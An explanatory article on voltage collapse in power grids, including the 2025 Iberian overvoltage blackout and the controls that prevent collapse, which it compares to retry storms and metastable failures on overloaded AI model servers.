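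The loss of this absorption raised the voltage elsewhere. Near Badajoz, the last reading before the plants there disconnected was about 430 to 434 kV. Their absorption was then lost too, and the next group of plants disconnected one second later. According to a passage of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 per unit for only 16 seconds. Europe's incident scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds, so the rise that blacked out two countries did not count as one.

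The disconnected plants had also been supplying active power. With too little generation left, the frequency fell and Iberia lost synchronism with the rest of the continental grid. Automatic schemes then disconnected customers, as designed, to restore the balance between generation and demand. These schemes were built for a shortage of active power and could not correct the overvoltage. Disconnecting demand may have made it worse, because it reduces the load on the lines. Voltage reached zero at 12:33:30, according to the Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025).

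More than 50 million people lost power for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. According to Digital Substation, load fell by 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

The order of events in the last seconds is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that not all the data had accurate time stamps and that some disconnections may be missing. Several plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why their units tripped. The broad pattern is better supported, because the measured voltage rose as the plants disconnected.

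### How an overvoltage cascade grows

In an overvoltage cascade, each plant that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage at the plants still connected. How far the cascade spreads depends on how much the voltage rises with each disconnection and how close together the plants' voltage limits are.

Suppose ten plants are absorbing reactive power when a disturbance raises the voltage to 1.100 per unit. If all ten have a limit of 1.100, they all disconnect at once. Now suppose their limits are 0.002 apart, from 1.100 to 1.118. Only the first plant disconnects immediately. If its loss raises the voltage by 0.001, the voltage reaches 1.101 and the sequence stops. If each loss raises the voltage by 0.003, the second plant disconnects at 1.103, the voltage rises to 1.106, and every later plant follows. The rise per loss divided by the spacing between limits is 0.5 when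 the sequence stops and 1.5 when it continues. This ratio corresponds to λ, the average number of further failures per failure in a branching process, and has the same critical value of 1.

Disconnection limits were nearly identical in Virginia in 2024 and more spread out in Spain in 2025. But varied limits alone do not make a grid safe. The panel found that many settings in Spain did not follow the rules or suit the grid's needs, and some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood. A few plants with limits set too low can start a cascade that the others would have avoided.

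The delay before a relay acts is as important as its voltage limit. Some Spanish plants disconnected instantly, leaving no time for the voltage to come back down. In *The Race between Protection and Control*, Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026) simulated the loss of a load in a 39-node test grid, which pushed one plant above its limit. With a relay delay of 0.16 seconds and no other response, that plant tripped and nine more followed. When plants together absorbed an extra 48 megavars, starting a tenth of a second after the disturbance, the first relay reset 28 milliseconds before it would have tripped, and every plant stayed connected.

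With a delay of 20 milliseconds or less, some plants could not be kept connected, because even the fastest device in the simulations had not yet responded. Manually switched reactors took 30 seconds. Albustami and colleagues chose grids that were already close to their limits and followed each for only two seconds, so the results do not show how often such cascades would occur in ordinary operation. They do explain how a correctly built relay can still be too fast for the grid around it. A longer delay exposes the plant's equipment to the high voltage for longer, so an owner choosing alone may prefer a short one.

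### The reverse of a classic collapse

Spain's blackout reversed most features of the voltage collapses in Tokyo and South-East Europe:

| | Classic voltage collapse | Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive power | Too little | Too much |
| Transmission lines | Heavily loaded | Lightly loaded |
| Voltage | Falls throughout | Rises until generators are lost, then falls to zero |
| Local devices | Restore demand | Disconnect plants |
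| Useful responses | Add capacitors, shed load | Add reactors, keep plants connected |

The Iberian event was a cascading failure that spread through the voltage. The Spanish plants disconnected from the grid instead of drawing harder on it, and they were not competing for a supply. The event lacked the peak in output and the load restoration that a voltage collapse requires, so the nose curve does not explain it.

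Both kinds of failure involve feedback through a shared voltage. A tap changer that restores its customers' voltage lowers the voltage on the transmission side for others, and a plant that disconnects because of high voltage raises it further for the plants that remain. In both cases the device measures conditions at its own location and does nothing to limit its effect elsewhere. The speed of the feedback also matters in both, although the Iberian cascade left far less time than the minutes available in a typical long-term collapse. According to the final report, as Albustami and Taha cite it, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

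The 2024 blackout in South-East Europe had some of the same causes, and Power Magazine reports that the panel amended two recommendations from its investigation of that blackout to cover rapid rises in voltage as well. An operator who prepares only for low voltage can make high voltage more likely, for example by leaving too many capacitors or too few reactors connected.

### Who was responsible?

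The panel's mandate did not include assigning liability. The government, the grid operator and the generating companies have each emphasised different parts of the evidence.

The Spanish government's committee reported in June 2025 that the grid had too little capacity to control voltage. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, had scheduled ten conventional plants to regulate voltage on 28 April. One of them, in Andalusia, became unavailable the evening before. Red Eléctrica arranged a substitute for the night, then concluded from its security checks that it did not need one during the day. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reports that the number of these plants finally connected was the lowest since the start of the year.

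According to Balkan Green Energy News, the committee also found that several generating units did not respond adequately when the operator told them to lower the voltage, and that some supplied reactive power when they should have absorbed it. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the minister responsible, Sara Aagesen, said some plants had disconnected before the voltage passed the regulatory thresholds.

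Red Eléctrica (2025) defended its response to the oscillations. It said the fixed-power setting on the link to France had proved highly effective over the years, and denied that the setting had deprived Spain of any support from the rest of Europe. After the final report, it again denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Red Eléctrica was represented on the panel, but experts from two unaffected operators, in Austria and Hungary, led the work.

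The electricity company Endesa considers the fixed power factor rule the core problem because it limited what renewable plants could contribute. Endesa also acknowledges that many conventional plants lacked the means to respond to sharp fluctuations. Spain's solar association, UNEF, blames those conventional plants, objecting in pv magazine that they had been paid to control the voltage but had not absorbed the reactive power. Solar plants could already have regulated voltage, but the rules did not let them.

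The final report supports part of each account. Renewable plants that held a fixed power factor were following the rules, so whoever wrote and kept those rules is mainly responsible for that weakness. Conventional plants that missed their reactive power targets, and plants that disconnected too early, are harder to excuse. Red Eléctrica relied on manual switching and, pv magazine reports, could not monitor in real time how far the reactive power it received fell short of what the grid needed. The panel's simulations showed that larger reactive reserves could have prevented the cascade, but they can't establish who should have supplied those reserves. The operator could have scheduled more plants, the plants already running could have delivered more, or regulators could have let renewable plants help control voltage.

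The blackout also prompted an argument about renewable energy. Solar and wind plants made up most of the generation that disconnected, and their fixed power factor helped raise the voltage. But both problems came from rules and settings that owners and regulators can change. Conventional generators have heavy rotors whose inertia slows any change in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Iberia would have fallen out of step even with much higher inertia, though some commentators blamed a shortage of it.

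Spain changed its voltage control rules in June 2025. By October, Red Eléctrica (2025) had received 168 applications to provide the new dynamic service, 125 of them from solar, wind and similar plants. Only 24 of those were ready to begin tests, and some others had declared that they could not follow a voltage target. Red Eléctrica has also warned regulators of further sudden voltage swings, according to pv magazine. The grid operator blamed abrupt changes in renewable plants' schedules and the response time of the plants that regulate voltage. It asked for urgent temporary changes to its operating procedures to keep the swings from disconnecting more generators or customers.

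## How grids stop a voltage collapse

A voltage collapse continues only while devices keep restoring demand that the grid can't meet. Operators can keep demand well below the maximum power the grid can deliver, raise that maximum, stop the devices from restoring demand, or, as a last resort, disconnect some customers.

### Margins and reserves

A security margin is the largest increase in demand after which the grid would still survive a given fault. Operators can't read it from the voltage, because the voltage can stay near normal almost up to the tip of the nose curve. *Emergency Voltage Stability Controls* (2007), an overview by Van Cutsem and Vournas, recommends control-room software that keeps recalculating the margin in megawatts.

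In *Decentralized tap changer blocking and load shedding against voltage instability*, Capitanescu, Otomega and colleagues (2009) worked with the French grid operator, RTE, to simulate 361 faults in western France. At the starting level of demand, only two faults made the grid unstable. When they raised demand by 500 MW, less than 5% of the region's load, nine more faults did so.

If the margin is too small, operators can start generators near the customers or shift production to generators already running there. These measures cost money, and operators cannot afford to prepare for every combination of faults. They therefore keep a margin against the likely faults and rely on automatic emergency action for the rest.

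Reactive reserves keep the maximum deliverable power from shrinking after a fault. Operators connect capacitors early so that generators, which respond faster, still have spare rotor current when a line fails. Raising the generators' voltage also raises the maximum. In the star network of the worked example, the maximum is E²L/4, so the weakened line (L = 0.75) can deliver only 0.1875 of the 0.20 that the loads need. Raising E from 1 to 1.05 would increase the maximum to 0.207, which is enough. Real generators have little room for such an increase. They also have to raise their voltages together, because otherwise one may supply reactive power that its neighbour absorbs.

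### Coordinated regional control

A generator's regulator controls only the voltage at its own terminals. After a fault, the nearest generators therefore supply most of the extra reactive power and may reach their limits while others still have plenty in reserve. France and Italy added a slower layer, called secondary voltage control. It measures the voltage at a few representative points in each region and adjusts the generators' voltage targets to hold it steady. Each generator then supplies reactive power in proportion to its capability.

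This gives the grid some extra margin, but Van Cutsem warns that if demand grows beyond what the grid can deliver, regional control keeps the voltage flat for longer and makes the final fall sharper, because all the generators run out of reserves at about the same time. Without it, they would reach their limits one after another, and the voltage would drop a little each time. Regional control removes these early drops, which makes voltage a poorer warning, so operators who use it also need to monitor the remaining reserves.

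The control takes about a minute to respond, roughly as long as tap changers do. Its designers intended it mainly for normal operation, and Van Cutsem and Vournas think it would have to act faster in an emergency.

### Stopping the tap changers

Since tap changers restore much of the demand in a slow collapse, operators can gain time by changing what they do:

| Action | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
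| Blocking | The tap changer stays at its present ratio | Voltages stay as low as they have already become |
| Lowering the target, typically by 5% | Customers' voltage falls, and so does their demand | Works only if the loads draw less at lower voltage |
| Locking | The tap changer moves to a preset ratio and stays there | The best ratio varies with conditions |
| Reversing | The tap changer supports the transmission voltage instead of the customers' | Needs new control logic and measurements from elsewhere |

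Van Cutsem and Vournas rate reversing as the most effective of the four, but the other three are easier to introduce because most existing controllers already support them. Lowering the target would help less on a grid with many air conditioners like the ones Zanelli and colleagues measured. Those units still drew 94% of their normal active power at a voltage of 0.9 per unit.

By 2009, RTE had a scheme in service in western France that could block the tap changers on 528 transformers in four areas. It acted when the voltage at one chosen point in an area fell too low. Capitanescu and colleagues report that it had helped keep the grid running a few times. In one of their simulations, blocking took effect 30 seconds after a line failed, before any tap changer had moved.

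Blocking each tap changer on local measurements alone can leave some customers with low voltage while others recover. Escobar and Valverde simulated this on a standard model of the Nordic grid in *Emergency Control of Transmission Voltages by Coordinating DERs From Multiple Substations* (2026). Each tap changer stopped once its transmission-side voltage had been below 0.9 per unit for three seconds. The grid did not collapse, and three better-placed substations returned to normal voltage, but this lowered the voltage at their neighbours. The customers behind the first transformer to block ended up at 0.91 per unit because the tap changers that were still moving kept pulling their voltage down.

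If thermostats or other devices also bring demand back, none of these actions can restore a lasting equilibrium, and operators have to disconnect load.

### What a delay costs

Load shedding reduces the demand that the remaining devices restore. On the nose curve, this moves the vertical demand line left until the line crosses the curve again. This helps only if the grid can still reach a crossing point.

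Suppose the loads on the weakened line lower their total demand from 0.20 to 0.18. Setting 0.5625G/(G + 0.75)² equal to 0.18 gives a stable point at G = 0.5 and an unstable one at G = 1.125. If the loads cut demand before G passes 1.125, G settles at 0.5 and the voltage at 0.6. If they cut it after that, they receive less than 0.18, their controllers keep raising G, and the voltage still collapses.

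After that, only a deeper cut will work. The table gives the approximate minimum cut at different times after the fault, in the model's time units. In the fourth column, the loads lower their demand but keep their present conductance. In the last column, operators disconnect a share of the load, which immediately removes that share's conductance.

| Time | G | Voltage | Cut if loads lower their demand | Cut if operators disconnect load |
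|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 6% | 6% |
| 47 | 1.125 | 0.40 | 10% | 9% |
| 62 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 17% | 13% |
| 89 | 3 | 0.20 | 40% | 28% |
| 146 | 10 | 0.07 | 76% | 54% |

The necessary cut stays the same for the first 22 units of time, then keeps growing, and by time 146 it is more than half of the load. Operators of a real grid may have to act sooner, because generators can fall out of step, motors can stall and relays can disconnect lines. Van Cutsem argues that a slow collapse does not always leave time to act, contrary to common belief. After a severe fault, operators may have to shed load within seconds, and preventing large motors from stalling can require action within 1.5 seconds.

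However, waiting briefly can sometimes reduce how much load must be shed. For one simulated fault on the Hydro-Québec grid, the necessary cut was smallest when made 15 to 20 or 35 to 40 seconds after the fault. The grid has automatic devices that disconnect reactors when the voltage is low, which frees reactive power. Shedding load sooner raised the voltage and reset these devices before they acted.

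### Automatic load shedding

During the Greek blackout of July 2004, operators tried to shed load manually but ran out of time. Automatic schemes avoid this delay, but their designers have to choose the voltage that triggers them. If it is too high, the scheme will disconnect customers after faults the grid would have survived. If it is too low, the scheme will act late and have to shed more load.

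Hydro-Québec's scheme uses the average voltage of five substations around Montréal. A single fault can lower the voltage at one of them considerably but hardly changes the average. The scheme has three main rules, each of which can act once:

| Average voltage below | For at least | Load shed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 per unit | 11 seconds | 400 MW |
| 0.92 per unit | 9 seconds | 400 MW |
| 0.90 per unit | 6 seconds | 700 MW |

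Once any of these has acted, a fourth rule can shed further blocks of 100 to 250 MW until the average is back above 0.95. It waits three seconds before each block to measure the effect of the last one. In a simulated loss of two lines, the scheme shed 700 MW, and the minimum needed was 650 MW. Because the scheme corrects itself as it goes, its designers did not have to predict exactly how the loads would behave.

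The location of the cut matters too. Disconnecting load anywhere helps to restore the frequency when a grid is short of active power, but when the grid is short of reactive power, a cut in the wrong place has to be larger.

Simple controllers can find a reasonable place to shed load without communicating, because each responds to the voltage changes the others cause. Otomega and Van Cutsem, in *Undervoltage load shedding using distributed controllers*, proposed giving each zone its own controller, which measures the local transmission voltage and sheds load there. Capitanescu and colleagues tested this design with 51 zones on their model of western France. Controllers shed the most load where the voltage falls furthest. Each cut also raises the voltage in neighbouring zones, which slows or stops the controllers there.

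Capitanescu and colleagues chose to block tap changers when the voltage fell below 0.90 per unit and to shed load when it fell below 0.85, so that blocking would come first. With the best settings, a controller waited three seconds and then shed about 10 MW for each 0.01 per unit that the voltage was below 0.85. Only 14 of the 51 controllers had to act in the tested scenarios. But 15 of the 186 combinations of settings the researchers tried let the voltage fall too far after at least one fault.

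### Detecting a tap step that fails

A fixed voltage threshold can't distinguish a low but stable voltage from the start of a collapse. *Local Identification of Voltage Emergency Situations* (2008), by Vournas and Van Cutsem, describes a more direct test, LIVES, which checks whether a tap changer's steps are still raising customers' voltage.

When a tap changer takes a step, it raises its own customers' voltage and, by restoring their demand, lowers everyone else's. If all the tap changers in an area take one step of size s, the voltage behind transformer i changes by

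ΔVᵢ = s(bᵢ − Σcᵢⱼ).

Here bᵢ is how much the voltage at transformer i rises per unit step of its own tap changer, and cᵢⱼ is how much it falls per unit step of the tap changer at transformer j. The tap changers are stable if, at every transformer, bᵢ is larger than the sum of the cᵢⱼ. As a grid weakens, the sum grows until it exceeds bᵢ at some transformer, and the voltage there falls even though its tap changer is acting to raise it.

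LIVES averages the customers' voltage over one interval between the tap changer's steps, to smooth out noise and brief swings. If the voltage is still too low after a step, LIVES records the average at that moment. It raises an alarm if the average then stays below the recorded value for a full interval. Otherwise, it starts again after the next step.

Vournas and Van Cutsem tested LIVES on three versions of a Nordic test grid that lost the same line. In the most heavily loaded version, the first alarm came at 54 seconds and the collapse at 102. With 240 MW less load, the first alarm came at 753 seconds and the collapse at 825. When the load was another 30 MW lower, the grid survived and LIVES gave no alarm. It also gave no alarm at a transformer on the edge of the troubled area whose tap changer was still working.

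*Efficiency of blocking OLTC automation, and its impact on LTVS* (Nordberg, 2025) reports less encouraging results from testing LIVES on the Swedish grid operator's model, at peak load with several faults in succession. Without any response, the voltage collapsed after 467 seconds. Blocking each tap changer when its alarm came delayed the collapse to 528 seconds, and moving it back one step delayed it to 589 seconds. Nordberg concludes that LIVES can't save an unstable grid on its own but may reduce how much load must be shed.

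LIVES also gave some false alarms on stable grids in Sweden, possibly because its condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability.

A local alarm is useful only if many controllers respond to it. When the star network is past the point of maximum power, a load that steps back alone receives even less power, but if all the loads step back, they all receive more.

### When local generation makes things worse

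Small generators near customers can also regulate voltage. Aristidou, Valverde and Van Cutsem (2017), in *Contribution of distribution network control to voltage stability*, simulated a grid with 40 local networks, each with 22 small generators. A controller in each network adjusted the generators' reactive power to keep customers' voltages between 0.98 and 1.03 per unit.

After a mild fault, this worked well. The number of tap steps fell from 112 to 35, and the transmission voltage was slightly higher. After a severe fault, the result depended on how quickly the controllers responded:

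| Voltage control in the local networks | Time of collapse |
|---|---|
| Tap changers only | About 225 seconds |
| Generators that leave room for expected tap steps | About 375 seconds |
| Generators that respond at once | About 165 seconds |

In the second case, the controllers responded late because they overestimated what the tap changers would achieve. The collapse came later, but the transmission voltage stayed unacceptably low until then.

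In the third case, the small generators supplied so much reactive power that the local networks' draw on the transmission grid fell from 750 to 200 megavars. But they also restored the customers' voltage, and therefore their demand, much faster than tap changers could. The large generators therefore faced a higher load when they reached their limits, and five limiters acted in succession. The collapse came earlier, and operators would have had less warning of it because the transmission voltage was higher than in the other two cases until about 150 seconds. LIVES would not have helped either, because the customers' voltage was recovering.

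The same generators could prevent the collapse when the controllers lowered their voltage targets by 5% instead of holding them. Tap changers alone needed an 8% reduction, which left some customers below 0.90 per unit. The quick controllers needed an alarm from the transmission grid. Aristidou and colleagues assumed this alarm would come at 80 seconds, when three large generators had reached their limits. The grid still survived if the alarm came at 140 seconds, but not if it came after 145.

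### Coordinating many substations

Escobar and Valverde designed a central controller for 11 substations in the Nordic test grid, where local generation supplied 20% of demand. Every ten seconds, the controller uses a model of the grid to predict the effect of its actions over the next 30 seconds. It then chooses tap steps and requests reactive power from the local generators. Each substation broadcasts its request as a whole number between −5 and 5, and the generators don't need to reply.

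The controller also monitors how close the grid is to its maximum deliverable power. Sensors on the main lines into the area measure the change in delivered power and divide it by the change in the area's conductance. In the star network, this ratio is the slope of P with respect to G, which turns negative past the maximum.

Escobar and Valverde compared the design with no control and with a local scheme in which each substation managed its own tap changer and generators:

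| | No control | Local scheme | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Collapse | Survives, with oscillating voltages | Survives |
| Generator limiters activated | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average voltage deviation (per unit) | 0.035 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Average slope | 0.053 | −0.038 | 0.493 |
| Tap steps | 135 | 113 | 99 |

(One limiter did act during the central controller's run but later reset.)

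On average, the local scheme kept the voltage as close to normal as the central controller did, but it left the grid much nearer its limit. Voltages under the local scheme oscillated because each substation's corrections disturbed its neighbours. The central controller sometimes used a substation's tap changer to lower the voltage for that substation's own customers, because that helped the area as a whole.

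The central controller worked when its grid model had random errors of about 10%, and when three of the substations had no generation available. But it began to act 10 seconds after the fault, while the local scheme waited about 80 seconds for an alarm, so some of the difference between them may come from the earlier start rather than from coordination. Escobar and Valverde tested only one fault and left out thermostats. They also had to override part of the controller's model by hand after it performed poorly in early trials.

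### What local rules can't do

Local rules work best for shedding load in an emergency. They are fast, they keep working if communications fail, and each controller can infer enough from the voltage about what the others have done. They are much less reliable when each controller is designed to restore its own customers' voltage, because success at one substation can bring the whole grid closer to collapse.

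Sharing a shortage fairly also requires information that no single load can measure. Avraam and colleagues designed a controller for the star network that gives each flexible load a ceiling on its conductance. If Dᵢ is the load's demand, D is the total demand and sᵢ is the load's agreed share of any shortfall, the ceiling is

[Dᵢ − sᵢ(D − E²L/4)] / (E/2)².

On the weakened line, the shortfall is 0.0125. If the two loads share it equally, each has a ceiling of 0.375 and receives 0.094. If only the first load is flexible, it has a ceiling of 0.35 and receives 0.0875, and the other load gets its full 0.10. Avraam and colleagues prove that the resulting equilibrium is stable. In their simulations, the voltage still collapsed when the inflexible loads alone demanded more than the maximum.

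The formula requires the total demand and the line's present capacity. If the controller still used the capacity from before the fault, the one flexible load would have a ceiling of 0.6. The voltage would settle at 0.33 instead of 0.5, without collapsing, and the flexible load would receive only 0.067.

After the 2004 blackout, Greek engineers combined the two approaches. They designed schemes that automatically shed load after the loss of either a double line from a large power station near Athens or two 300 MW generating units in the Peloponnese. Low voltage was too common on that grid to serve as a trigger. Operators at the national control centre arm the schemes when their software shows that the margin is small. If either loss occurs, local equipment detects it and sheds the load without a further decision from the centre.

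## Repeated requests to an overloaded AI model server

The server that runs an AI model can get stuck in an overload much as a weakened grid does. An AI agent works by sending calls to a model and waiting for each reply. If a reply takes too long, the software around the agent sends the same call again. OpenAI's Python library retries twice by default. A retry makes sense for the program that sends it, because many faults are brief and a second attempt often succeeds. But if the reply was late because the server was behind, the retry adds to its work. Other calls then wait longer, and more of them time out and are retried.

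Engineers call repeated requests to an overloaded server a retry storm. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that retries multiply demand just when capacity is falling. Load restoration in a power grid is dangerous for the same reason.

### Failures that outlast their trigger

A retry storm can become a metastable failure, in which a temporary shock degrades a system and the system's own feedback keeps it degraded, sometimes long after the shock ends. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues introduced the term in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021) for a pattern they had seen over years of operating large computer systems. Brooker (2021) recommended the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because control engineers and operations researchers already knew such problems well.

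In this scheme, a system is stable if its load is low enough for it to recover from temporary overloads. At a higher load it is vulnerable. It copes in ordinary conditions, but a strong enough shock can push it into the metastable state, in which its goodput (the rate at which it completes useful work) stays very low. Operators accept vulnerability so that the same equipment can serve more users.

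*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Many lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly shedding load. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers used load shedding as one of the signs for selecting cases.

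*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can handle an average of 10 requests per second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. When arrivals rose to 20 per second for 200 seconds, the queue filled, and it was still full 600 seconds after the surge. Without retries, a queue of this kind has no metastable state. It drains if requests arrive more slowly than the server handles them and grows if they arrive faster. Even with retries, the simulated server recovered quickly when arrivals were cut to 8 per second.

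### Parts that are stabilising on their own

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to how the parts interact. In the paper's small model, a server can handle 35 requests per time step, and 30 new ones arrive each step. Clients repeat any unanswered request every four steps, without limit. New requests and retries wait in one queue, and the server takes them in order of arrival.

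The server and its clients can each recover from a shock, depending on what the other does. The server clears its backlog as long as fewer than 35 requests and retries arrive per step. The clients clear their list of unanswered requests as long as answers come faster than new requests. But when that list is long, the clients send retries, which lengthen the server's queue. When the queue is long, the server answers whatever is next, which may be a retry of a request it has already answered, and answering it again doesn't shorten the clients' list.

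A queue of 140 takes the server four steps to clear. If a surge leaves a shorter queue, the server answers requests before clients repeat them, and its spare capacity of 5 per step gradually drains the queue. With a longer queue, every request arrives more than once. The approximate effect is:

| Wait in the queue | Times each request arrives | Total arriving per step | Different requests answered per step |
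|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 steps | 1 | 30 | Up to 35 |
| 4 to 8 steps | 2 | 60 | 17 |
| 8 to 12 steps | 3 | 90 | 12 |
| 12 to 16 steps | 4 | 120 | 9 |

The server handles 35 items per step in every row with a backlog, but the useful share of that work shrinks. In a voltage collapse, by contrast, the delivered power itself falls.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable fault as a cycle in which each part of a system can destabilise the next. They prove that every metastable failure requires such a fault, provided that each part's distance from its goal can be measured by a number that its own actions never increase. A fault does not always lead to a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the parts act. In the model, clients can prevent the failure by waiting longer before each successive retry, a method called exponential backoff. The researchers prefer having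 the server answer new requests before retries, which avoids the extra waiting.

Their account also covers failures without retries. At a large gaming platform, a manager program was responsible for keeping enough servers awake. After some servers crashed, others became too overloaded to send the regular signals that showed they were working. The manager program treated them as crashed, put them to sleep and woke others. Servers went to sleep faster than their replacements woke up, so the remaining servers had even more work and also failed to send their signals. The number of active servers kept oscillating even after the crashed ones had recovered.

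### An overload experiment

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (Zhang and Wang, November 2026) reported retry storms on a real AI model server. Zhang and Wang ran three open models, one at a time, on a single graphics processor (GPU) with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they studied most closely, the server could handle about 2.8 calls per second, each with a prompt of about 12,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes).

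Calls arrived at 0.6 times the server's capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then at 0.6 times capacity for 12 minutes. A client timed out after 120 seconds on an attempt and retried within three seconds, making up to four attempts per call.

During the surge, work arrived faster than the server could process it, by 1.7 times capacity, which over 107 seconds left a backlog of about 182 seconds of work. A call that joined the queue at the end of the surge therefore could not get a reply within 120 seconds. Without retries, the spare 0.4 of capacity would clear the backlog in about 455 seconds. But a call that keeps timing out and being retried creates four pieces of work, so calls arriving at 0.6 times capacity can create work at 2.4 times capacity.

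Zhang and Wang also varied what happened to abandoned attempts. With cancellation on, the server stopped working on an attempt when its client gave up. With cancellation off, it carried on. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, counting a call as delivered if its full reply came within 14 minutes:

| Retries | Cancellation | Calls after the surge delivered | Service recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
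| Off | Off | 72–75% | After 480–540 seconds |
| Off | On | 89–91% | After 360 seconds |
| On | Off | None | No |
| On | On | 13–15% | No |

The other two models also recovered in every run without retries and in no run with retries. With both retries and cancellation on, they delivered 28 to 38% of the later calls.

When retries were on and cancellation was off, the server completed work at 95 to 98% of its capacity, but none of that work reached the later callers in time.

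Smaller surges did less harm. After a surge of 1.5 times capacity, which left 54 seconds of backlog, all three models recovered despite retries. A surge of twice capacity left about 107 seconds of backlog, close to the clients' deadline, and two of the three recovered. Zhang and Wang ran each of these tests only once per model, so the exact surge size that prevents recovery is uncertain.

This failure corresponds to the second route to voltage collapse, in which an equilibrium exists but the system can't return to it. The server had enough capacity for the calls that arrived after the surge, just as the undamaged direct-current network had enough for its loads after a long short circuit. Retries can multiply demand by at most the number of attempts per call. With four attempts per call, arrivals below a quarter of capacity could not sustain an overload. When calls arrive at 0.6 times capacity,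 even the three attempts that OpenAI's library makes by default could raise demand to 1.8 times capacity.

### Where the computation went

In the detailed traces of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, every recorded cancellation reached the server within half a second of the client's departure. The timing of the next attempt caused the problem.

The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the GPU less than half a second before its deadline. Zhang and Wang infer from the timing that the server began to process the prompt, the client timed out, and the server cancelled the work. The client then sent another retry, which joined the back of the queue. This loop would explain why the server was busy but completed less than 1% of the calls it had capacity for.

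Between 79 and 85% of the prompt tokens the server computed were for attempts it later cancelled. Between a quarter and just over half of that work was already on the GPU when the server cancelled the attempt, so it could not stop the work. Processing prompts in smaller steps reduced this share and raised delivery to between 21 and 24%, but service still did not recover. A retry could reuse the previous attempt's work only for the first 2,000 tokens, which were the same in every prompt.

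Much of the wasted work did not appear in the server's own statistics. vLLM counts a prompt's tokens only after the model produces its first output token, so the counter missed a third to half of the prompt tokens that the server computed. An operator relying on that counter would have underestimated how much work the server was doing, much as a grid operator can misjudge the margin to voltage collapse when capacitors keep the voltage near normal.

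### Refusing retries or attaching them to running work

A retry budget is a form of load shedding that limits retries to a small share of traffic. In the experiment, a proxy, which is a program between the clients and the server, rejected retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts over the past minute. It also sent each rejected client a waiting time.

The alternative is coalescing, which sheds no requests. If the server is still working on the first attempt when the retry arrives, the proxy attaches the retry to that work instead of adding it to the queue, and the client receives the result.

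Both methods restored service on all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with cancellation off, the results were as follows, where "later calls" are those that arrived at least two minutes after the surge:

| Control | Later calls answered within 120 seconds | Later calls answered within 14 minutes | Surge calls answered within 14 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 51–53% |
| Retry budget | 78–82% | 82–85% | 51–54% |
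| Coalescing | 83–90% | All | All |

The budget saved the later calls but barely helped those that arrived during the surge. With coalescing, every call got a reply, although nearly half of the surge calls got it late.

With cancellation added, the budget answered 99% of later calls within 120 seconds, because the server no longer worked on abandoned attempts, but it still lost about half of the surge calls. Coalescing stopped working when cancellation was immediate, because retries had no running work to join. When the proxy waited ten seconds before cancelling, coalescing again answered every call, and 89% of the later ones within 120 seconds. Coalescing is better for an agent that can't finish its task without a reply, but the budget with cancellation may be better for a service whose users have no use for late replies.

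The order in which the server took attempts also mattered. Limiting the proxy to 100 outstanding attempts restored service when the proxy switched to forwarding the newest first whenever a queue built up, but not when it forwarded the oldest first. With the switch to newest first, 93 to 94% of the surge calls got replies. The newest attempt has the most time left before its client gives up, so the server is more likely to finish it in time.

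Clients could also cut their retries before their own calls start to fail. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) proposes that a server warn its clients when its queue passes 80% of capacity or its processor use passes 90%. Clients would then reduce their retry budgets immediately. The warning would tell them something they cannot learn from their own timeouts, like the alarm that fast voltage controllers needed from the transmission grid.

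No AI model made any decisions in Zhang and Wang's experiment. The prompts were random sequences of tokens, and fixed rules determined the timeouts, retries and cancellations. The failure came from ordinary software around the model, so a model with better judgement would not have prevented it.

The experiment is strong evidence that a real model server can fail this way, but weaker evidence of how often agents would cause such a failure. It used one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and one retry policy. If clients waited 600 seconds instead of 120, the loop could not start until the backlog reached about ten minutes. New calls also arrived on schedule whether or not earlier ones had been answered. That suits a service with many independent users, but an agent usually can't take its next step while it waits for a reply. If each agent has only one call outstanding, creating a two-minute queue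 on this server would take roughly 330 agents, so a smaller group could not have started the storm by itself.

### Agents that fail together

Evidence from actual or simulated agents is on a much smaller scale. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a stress test in which 100 agents lost their model provider at the same moment. The agents all retried at the same fixed interval, so their requests arrived in waves that exceeded the backup provider's rate limit each time. A quarter of the requests failed permanently, although the original fault was brief. Pandey and Singh recommend exponential backoff with random variation in the delays to spread out the retries.

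They also reproduced the problem with 100 simulated agents and a provider that accepted 15 requests per minute. At that rate, 100 requests take more than six and a half minutes even if they arrive evenly spaced, so the result depends heavily on how long the agents keep trying. It mainly demonstrates many agents making the same choice at once. This is weaker evidence of a collapse than the vLLM experiment, because a rate limit that only refuses excess requests does not reduce the number the provider serves.

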